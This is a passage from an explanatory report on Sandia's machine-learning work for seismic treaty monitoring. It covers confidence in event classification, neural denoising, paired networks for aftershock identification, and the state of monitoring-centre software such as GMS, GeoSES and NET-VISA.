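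Another method penalizes variance among different stations' scores for the same event, because an event has only one cause and the scores should agree. Dropout ignores a random fraction of each layer's nodes (small computing units) during training, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on a few. An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained networks, which makes the score less extreme when their outputs differ.

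Linville worked out how many labels a monitoring centre could accept without review if it set conservative confidence thresholds. For each training method, the table shows the individual model that could label the most single-station records automatically. The "harder bulletin" is an expert's very thorough list of Utah events from two weeks in January 2011.

| Training method | Accuracy | Single-station records labelled automatically | Events labelled automatically | Event accuracy on the harder bulletin |
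|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.8% | 0% | 72.0% | 87.9% |
| Dropout | 98.2% | 0% | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 97.2% | 61.8% | 96.3% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial and station agreement | 98.0% | 67.4% | 94.0% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial and dropout | 98.4% | 59.3% | 97.6% | 85.6% |
| All three | 97.8% | 63.8% | 98.8% | 84.1% |

The zeros probably mean that some wrong labels had the highest possible confidence, so no threshold could exclude them. Dropout alone did not solve this, but adversarial training largely did. Each method's most accurate model or ensemble was 98.3% to 98.6% accurate, but could label at most 62% of single-station records automatically. Overall, Linville estimated that about 65% of single-station records and 98% of events could be labeled automatically. She thought the single-station figure was promising for sparse networks used to look for small events.

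The results on the harder bulletin are less encouraging. Linville and colleagues classed about 86% of its events as mining-induced, a type missing from the labels in the 2019 catalogue. The standard model did best on this bulletin, and the model that could label the most events automatically did worst, getting about one event in six wrong. The shares labelled automatically appear to come from the regular catalogue, so we cannot use them to work out how many of these errors a threshold would have caught. Linville reported only "some evidence" that thresholds can reveal when a model is extrapolating beyond its training data.

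The network in the earlier comparison with amplitude ratios reached 94% to 100% accuracy on a version of the same bulletin, but its training data included mining-induced events from those two weeks. The difference suggests how much accuracy can depend on training with the right type of event.

### What Sandia means by credibility

Sandia says its researchers must aim for "prediction credibility" as well as accuracy, because high-consequence decisions require a model to capture the uncertainty in its predictions. Linville (2019) had similarly warned, in an abstract for a CTBTO conference, that a model's reported certainty can be unreliable for data unlike its training data. Credibility in this sense mainly means that people can rely on a model's confidence scores, which is possible even if the model gives no reason for its labels.

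In their 2018 poster, Linville and colleagues named the lack of insight into the physical basis of the labels as a major reason people were reluctant to use machine learning, and said that Sandia intended to work on it. Occlusion was one step toward providing that insight, but much of Sandia's later work on discrimination has been about confidence.

*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside Sandia, argues that treaty-monitoring software should not discard an event without giving a reason. Its model classifies automatically built events as real or not, rather than identifying their cause. It scores how well the detections fit a physical model of the event and checks for stations that should have detected the event but did not. An analyst can then see which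 part of the evidence did not fit.

Linville's 2020 slides ended with the question of whether Bayesian methods could give better estimates of uncertainty. An ordinary network has one value for each of its adjustable numbers. A Bayesian network has a range of plausible values for each, so it produces a range of predictions, and a wide range indicates uncertainty. Garcia, Linville and Catanach (2022), in *Assessing the Limits of Predictive Uncertainty in Seismic Event Discrimination*, tried two versions on a simplified set of blasts and earthquakes. The version that trained in an hour was still overconfident where it had no data, while the one that took six hours was confident only where it had examples.

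In *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling*, Linville (2023) proposed a different approach, combining models from across the United States in a system that would abstain when it was likely to be wrong. She noted that models trained in one region typically do not generalise well to another.

Linville, Garcia and Vieceli (2025), in *Exploring Data Set Bias and Decision Support with Predictive Uncertainty*, found that computationally intensive Bayesian approximations did not outperform simple ensembles. Training one such model on several catalogues together could also hide bias and make the uncertainty estimates less reliable, with little gain in performance. They called knowing when to trust these estimates "an open challenge".

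### From quarry blasts to nuclear tests

Quarry blasts are an imperfect substitute for nuclear tests in training data. Mines often set off many charges in quick succession, close to the surface and at known sites. An underground nuclear test is usually a single, deeper explosion, and a state trying to hide one could set it off at a new site or in a large underground chamber. A network trained on quarry blasts may have learned to recognise a rapid series of charges or particular mines, which would not help it detect a nuclear test.

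The share of blasts in the Utah data is also unrealistic. Nearly half of the records were of blasts, whereas a monitoring centre might record 10,000 earthquakes for every nuclear test. If a model mislabelled 1% of those earthquakes, it would produce 100 false alarms for each test, not counting those from mine blasts.

At Lawrence Livermore, Barama and Kong (2025) trained models on real nuclear explosions and reported an accuracy of around 90% in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*. Their training set contained 25,170 nuclear records, but these included several copies of each recording with different arrival times, so there were far fewer separate recordings. Many of the explosions also took place at the same few sites. To prevent the model from recognising a particular site or nuclear test, the researchers kept sources in the test data separate from those in the training data.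 Extra seismological measurements, such as the direction of the first ground motion, helped only slightly. This evaluation was much closer to the real task than the Utah one, and its result is not directly comparable with the 99.1% reported there.

*Event-Based Training in Label-Limited Regimes* (2022) describes how agreement between stations can help a network learn from unlabelled records. With few labelled events from Utah, this raised accuracy from 92% to 97%. But the method still needs many recordings, and hardly any exist for decoupled nuclear tests.

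Simulations can supply some of the missing examples. *Using Deep Learning Models to Characterize Subsurface Physical Parameters* (Harding, Preston and colleagues, 2024) simulated 71 buried chemical explosions in basalt, salt and tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash. A network trained on this data identified the type of ground from the ground motion 95.9% of the time, and whether the charge was in a cavity or packed tightly into the ground 99.9% of the time. These scores are probably too high, because data from the same simulation could appear in both training and validation. The researchers then used sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. They found that the network made little use of frequencies above 350 Hz, and that it used different frequencies to identify the ground and the cavity. *Exploring deep learning methods for characterizing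 near-source characteristics of buried explosions* (Harding, Preston and Eliassi, 2025) extended the work to 551 simulations and did not split any of them between training and validation. Lower frequencies were again more important for detecting a cavity, which is useful because high frequencies fade faster with distance. The models also gave promising results on recordings of real explosions at Blue Canyon Dome, but all the charges in that test were tightly packed, so it did not show whether the models can recognise a cavity.

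## Easing analysts' work and reaching monitoring centres

Sandia has also worked on two uses of machine learning that help analysts without labelling phases or causes. One removes noise from a record before anyone examines it, and the other compares records to pick out aftershocks, which take up a lot of analysts' time. Sandia's researchers tested both against methods that seismologists already use.

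### Separating signal from noise

Seismologists usually reduce noise with a frequency filter, which keeps one range of frequencies and discards the rest. This works poorly when the noise and the signal share frequencies. A filter can't remove traffic noise at 5 Hz, for example, without also removing the 5 Hz part of a P wave.

In *Deep Learning Denoising Applied to Regional Distance Seismic Data in Utah*, Tibi, Hammond and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network to separate signal from noise. They turned each record into a spectrogram, a grid showing the strength of ground motion at each time and frequency. For every cell, the network estimates what share of the motion is signal and what share is noise, producing two sets of estimates called masks. If a cell has a strength of 10 and the signal mask is 0.8 there, the software assigns 8 to the signal. It then converts the signal grid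 back into a record of ground motion. A mask can keep 5 Hz motion during the P wave and remove it a second earlier, which a fixed filter cannot do.

Training the network requires noisy records whose true signal is known, so the researchers made them by adding each of 3,188 very clear records from one Utah station to 20 randomly chosen stretches of real noise. This gave them 63,760 noisy records for training and testing.

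### The 2023 comparison

Tibi, Young and Porritt (2023) compared the network with frequency filters that passed 2 to 15 Hz and wavelet thresholding. Wavelet thresholding breaks a record into short pulses of different lengths and removes those no stronger than the noise just before the signal. The test used 4,780 constructed records based on 478 small Utah events, none of which were in the network's training data.

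The table gives average results. By the usual convention, a gain of 14 decibels (dB) makes the signal's amplitude about five times larger relative to the noise, and 9 dB makes it a little under three times larger. The distortion column compares the true signal with the error in the recovered one. At 11 dB the signal has about 13 times the energy of the error, and at 0 dB their energies are equal.

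| Method | Gain in SNR | Signal relative to distortion | Data processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia's network | 14 dB | 11 dB | 41 minutes |
| Wavelet thresholding | 18–20 dB | 1 dB | 0.1 minutes |
| Frequency filtering | 9 dB | 0–2 dB | 140 minutes |

Wavelet thresholding removed the most noise but badly distorted the amplitudes. It also processed only 0.1 minutes of data per second, enough to keep up with six continuous channels, while the neural network could keep up with more than 2,000 on one graphics processor.

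Seismologists need accurate amplitudes to estimate an explosion's size and to calculate P-to-S ratios. The network preserved amplitudes best, but its advantage was clear only for records that started with an SNR above 14 dB. Amplitudes recovered from fainter signals, such as those of a small test, are less trustworthy. For detection alone, the network could work on signals about as strong as the noise, whereas the researchers recommended filtering only for signals at least 6 dB above the noise, or about twice as strong.

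An expert analyst also tried to mark the first arrival on the processed records. The analyst succeeded on about as many of the network's records as when filtering the raw records the usual way, by choosing the best filter for each by hand. After wavelet thresholding, only about half the records were usable. The network could therefore save analysts the trial and error of choosing filters, though it didn't make more arrivals readable than a skilled analyst could.

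Most arrival times picked on the records cleaned by the network agreed closely with those from the hand-chosen filters. Some were much too early, perhaps because the network had left a trace of noise just before the signal. A P wave travels through the crust at about 6 kilometres per second, so a pick one second early can put the event about 6 kilometres too close to the station. With ordinary filtering, some picks were much too late.

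The network had an advantage in the test because the records came from the region and range of distances the researchers had trained it on. Wavelet thresholding needs no training examples, which may be why Tibi returned to thresholding in 2025 with a different transform.

### Denoising outside Utah

Koch, Tibi and Young (2023), in *Transferability of a Convolutional Neural Network Deep Denoiser*, extended the method to IMS stations. Their network used all three components of ground motion, whereas the original used only the vertical. They built more than 100,000 noisy records from IMS data and found that software could collect the noise samples without an analyst checking them. This reduces the work of retraining, which matters if each seismic network or region needs its own model.

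Sandia has also developed a newer version of the network that condenses its input with wavelets, which retain more detail than the method an ordinary convolutional network uses. *Expanding Wavelet-Transform-Based Neural Network Denoiser Performance Using Utah Regional Data* reports that the signals this version recovered had an average correlation of 0.85 with the true ones, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary network trained on the same data. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical shape.

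In 2024, Sandia planned to test the wavelet version in Nevada. Quinones and Tibi (2024), in *Transportability of a Convolutional Neural Network Seismic Denoising Model*, proposed running the Utah model on recordings of the 2020 Monte Cristo Range earthquakes and comparing it with a model trained only on Nevada data. They would then try transfer learning, which means training the Utah model further on Nevada records. Their abstract describes the plan but gives no results, so it doesn't show how much performance the Utah model loses in Nevada.

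The most recent work uses fibre-optic cables as sensors. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument sends laser pulses down a cable and measures how ground motion stretches each section. Cables can run through places where seismometers are hard to install, but they often have poor contact with the rock, so the records are noisy and the noise varies along the cable. *Using Unsupervised Deep Learning to Denoise Data From Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (Headen, Tibi and Hodgkinson, 2025) used recordings of nearby and distant events from a cable under Palo Alto, California.

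Their method needs no clean examples. It makes two copies of a noisy record, adds noise to them in different ways, and trains a network to predict one copy from the other. The network can't predict the random noise in one copy from the noise in the other, so it does best by reproducing the signal the copies share. The researchers described their results as preliminary.

### Why aftershocks are a problem

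A large earthquake can set off aftershocks for days or months. So many signals then reach the stations that association software has trouble telling which belong together. *Application of a Paired Neural Network to Aftershock Identification* (Conley, Donohoe and Greene, 2021) points out that aftershocks are of no interest for treaty monitoring, but that IDC analysts must still review and eliminate them, which delays the bulletins. Analysts can't ignore the area until the sequence ends, because a state could carry out a test there in the meantime.

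Aftershocks from the same part of a fault often have similar waveforms because their waves take nearly the same path to a station. The established way to find them is cross-correlation, in which software slides a known event's waveform, called a template, along the new data and calculates how well the two match at each position. This takes a lot of computing with many templates, and someone has to choose good ones while the aftershock sequence is still under way.

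Sandia's alternative is a paired neural network, made of two identical copies of one network. Each copy turns one of two records into a list of numbers. The distance between the lists is the score, which is near 0 for records that match and near 1 for records that don't. In the usual form of this training, the penalty for a matching pair at distance *d* is *d*², which pulls the lists together. For a non-matching pair closer than 1, the penalty is (1 − *d*)², which pushes them apart. The network learns to measure similarity in general, so in principle it can compare events from a sequence outside its training data.

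### From constructed pairs to real aftershocks

Conley and her co-authors tested the idea on constructed data. They added noise to clear P waves from IMS and other stations and trained the network on 48,000 pairs of the resulting records. Half the pairs contained the same recorded signal with different noise, and the other half contained different signals.

The test set had 400 matching pairs and 400 non-matching pairs. With thresholds set so that each method found about 90% of the matching pairs, cross-correlation wrongly matched 12 non-matching pairs and the network wrongly matched none. False matches are more dangerous than missed ones, because software that automatically removed supposed aftershocks could also remove an explosion. But the researchers chose the network's threshold using its results on the same test pairs, so its score of zero false matches is somewhat optimistic. Across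 all thresholds, the two methods performed almost equally.

The network had more trouble when two signals overlapped, as they do when aftershocks come in quick succession. It recognised 65% of the matching pairs with overlapping signals, and all 40 matches it missed were of this type.

Conley and colleagues also tried to measure the network's uncertainty. They scored each pair several times, switching off a different random set of connections each time, and calculated how much the scores varied. The variation was small for scores near 0 or 1 and larger for those in between, so an analyst could have picked out the doubtful pairs from the scores alone.

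Real aftershocks are harder to match than these pairs because they differ slightly in location, depth and the way the fault slips, whereas each matching pair in the test contained exactly the same signal. In *Testing a Paired Neural Network to Characterize Aftershock Sequences*, Emry, Donohoe and colleagues (2023) tested six models, all trained on constructed data, on two real sequences. The models generalised poorly. Further training on some of the aftershocks improved the results, but no such examples exist at the start of a new sequence, so analysts would have to label some when they were busiest.

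The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair to the networks. Emry, Donohoe and colleagues explain in *Testing Paired Neural Network Models for Aftershock Identification* that cross-correlation had originally found the events in both sequences, and that an expert had then checked them. A network would therefore get no credit for finding an aftershock that cross-correlation had missed. But this doesn't explain why the networks missed many of the matches that were in the data.

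*Exploring Paired Neural Networks to Rapidly Characterize Aftershock Events* (Emry, Donohoe and colleagues, 2024) describes more controlled tests to find out where the models went wrong. These used high-quality aftershock templates with their cross-correlation matches, pairs of very similar earthquakes in China, and simulated waveforms from a simple model of the Earth.

In 2025, Emry and colleagues reported that a model performed well on real repeating earthquakes, though less well than on data resembling its training set. This result is better than the one from 2023, but repeating earthquakes break almost the same patch of fault each time, so they are more alike than most aftershocks. The team was also looking for a way to tell in advance whether a training set represents the events a model will have to compare. Without such a method, a monitoring centre would have to wait for the next large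 earthquake to find out whether the model worked.

### The Geophysical Monitoring System

Analysts can use these models only once they are built into a monitoring centre's software, much of which dates from the 1990s. Sandia is developing the Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS) to replace the US NDC's version, and GMS was also meant to incorporate new research. *US NDC Modernization Project Overview* (Harris, 2014) lists new algorithms among the project's goals and gives NNSA research as an example of a possible source.

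Replacing the old software with the Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS) has taken longer than Sandia expected. Around 2018, the project description *Geophysical Monitoring System* gave the team six years to take GMS "from design to operational reality". The project later switched to delivering parts that could work alongside the old software, starting with a tool that checks whether stations are working properly. Harris, Aur and McMahon still described GMS as under development in *Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS) interactive analysis updates* (2025).

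The main part is now IAN ("interactive analysis"), a new analyst workstation that runs in a web browser. It is meant to replace the Analyst Review Station, the ageing program that IDC analysts use to build their bulletins. IAN lets analysts use standard methods to filter records, combine signals from an array's sensors, measure a wave's direction and slowness, and create and locate events. Neither Sandia's list of functions nor the IDC's includes a neural network for detecting signals, removing noise or matching aftershocks.

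Sandia has published GMS code openly since 2018, partly to help the IDC modernise its own system. *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound*, by Arnal, Zachar and colleagues, describes how the IDC adapts these releases to its own data. In 2025 the IDC was working from that year's January release, while its analysts still used the old workstation. It planned to keep developing the new one until 2028.

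Sandia's workstation, IAN, was still on trial at the IDC in late 2026. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 25 national data centres commented on IAN in a trial that ended in July 2025. The CTBTO scheduled another trial to cover the latest version of IAN and LocOO3D, Sandia's program for locating events, with an opening meeting on 14 and 15 October 2026. LocOO3D can use a three-dimensional model of wave speeds in the Earth, and the IDC is checking its results before adopting it.

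### Whether GeoSES replaces GMS

In April 2025, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the US NDC, began asking companies for ideas about the Geophysical Signal Exploitation System (GeoSES). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Space Force eyes overhauling 3 million lines of obsolescent software* (2025) reported that GeoSES would replace the US NDC's software, which has more than 3 million lines of code in over a dozen programming languages. This suggests GMS had not replaced the old system by then.

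GeoSES has much the same purpose as GMS, but it may not replace Sandia's work. OrangeSlices AI's *US Air Force Sources Sought* reproduces the project's scope, which includes "maximizing the use of prior code investments". That could cover GMS code as well as the old software. Sweetspot's *AFTAC's Geophysical Signal Exploitation System (GeoSES)*, a summary of the Air Force's documents, adds that the government asked companies how they would integrate their work with Sandia and the contractor Leidos. Most likely, a company would take over the overall replacement and Sandia would remain involved, but the documents don't show how much of GMS would survive.

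The Air Force hoped to award a contract between April and June 2026. Federal Compass' *AFTAC's Geophysical Signal Exploitation System (GeoSES)* (2025) shows that in mid-November 2025 the Air Force was still seeking information from companies. Public sources do not make clear whether it has since awarded a contract.

The scope calls for preserving "mission-proven" methods of detecting signals, building events and identifying their sources. A modular system should make it easier to add a neural network later, but the first job is to get these methods running in modern code.

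### What the centres use

Public sources do not show that any of Sandia's learned models runs in routine operation at the US NDC or the IDC. Even the detector that outperformed the IDC's automatic detections in Sandia's 2024 report appears publicly only as research. In 2023, Tibi and his co-authors wrote only that the denoiser "could provide a valuable addition" to existing processing. GMS code is openly available, but that does not show that a monitoring centre relies on it, and the parts on trial at the IDC use conventional methods.

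The lack of evidence means more for the IDC than for the US NDC. The IDC reports to all the treaty's signatories and publishes details of its software, so it would probably have mentioned using a Sandia neural network in its daily processing. The US NDC does part of its work in secret, and companies bidding for GeoSES need Top Secret clearance, so it could be using or testing a model without saying so.

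The IDC does use another machine-learning program, NET-VISA, for the association step. It came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the company Bayesian Logic and the CTBTO. NET-VISA learns from past analyst-reviewed bulletins how often events occur in each place and how much arrival times usually differ from predictions, then searches for the set of events that best explains the detections. Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, tested NET-VISA on 292 events from 2013 that were known from other sources. It found 135 of them, while the automatic bulletin SEL3 included 99.

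NET-VISA's developers presented the idea in 2009, and the IDC began running it alongside the existing association program in July 2017. Analysts started using its results systematically in January 2018, as an extra source of events to check. In 2025, 16 years after the first presentation, the treaty organisation's technical working group approved NET-VISA's bulletin as the new starting point for analysts' review.
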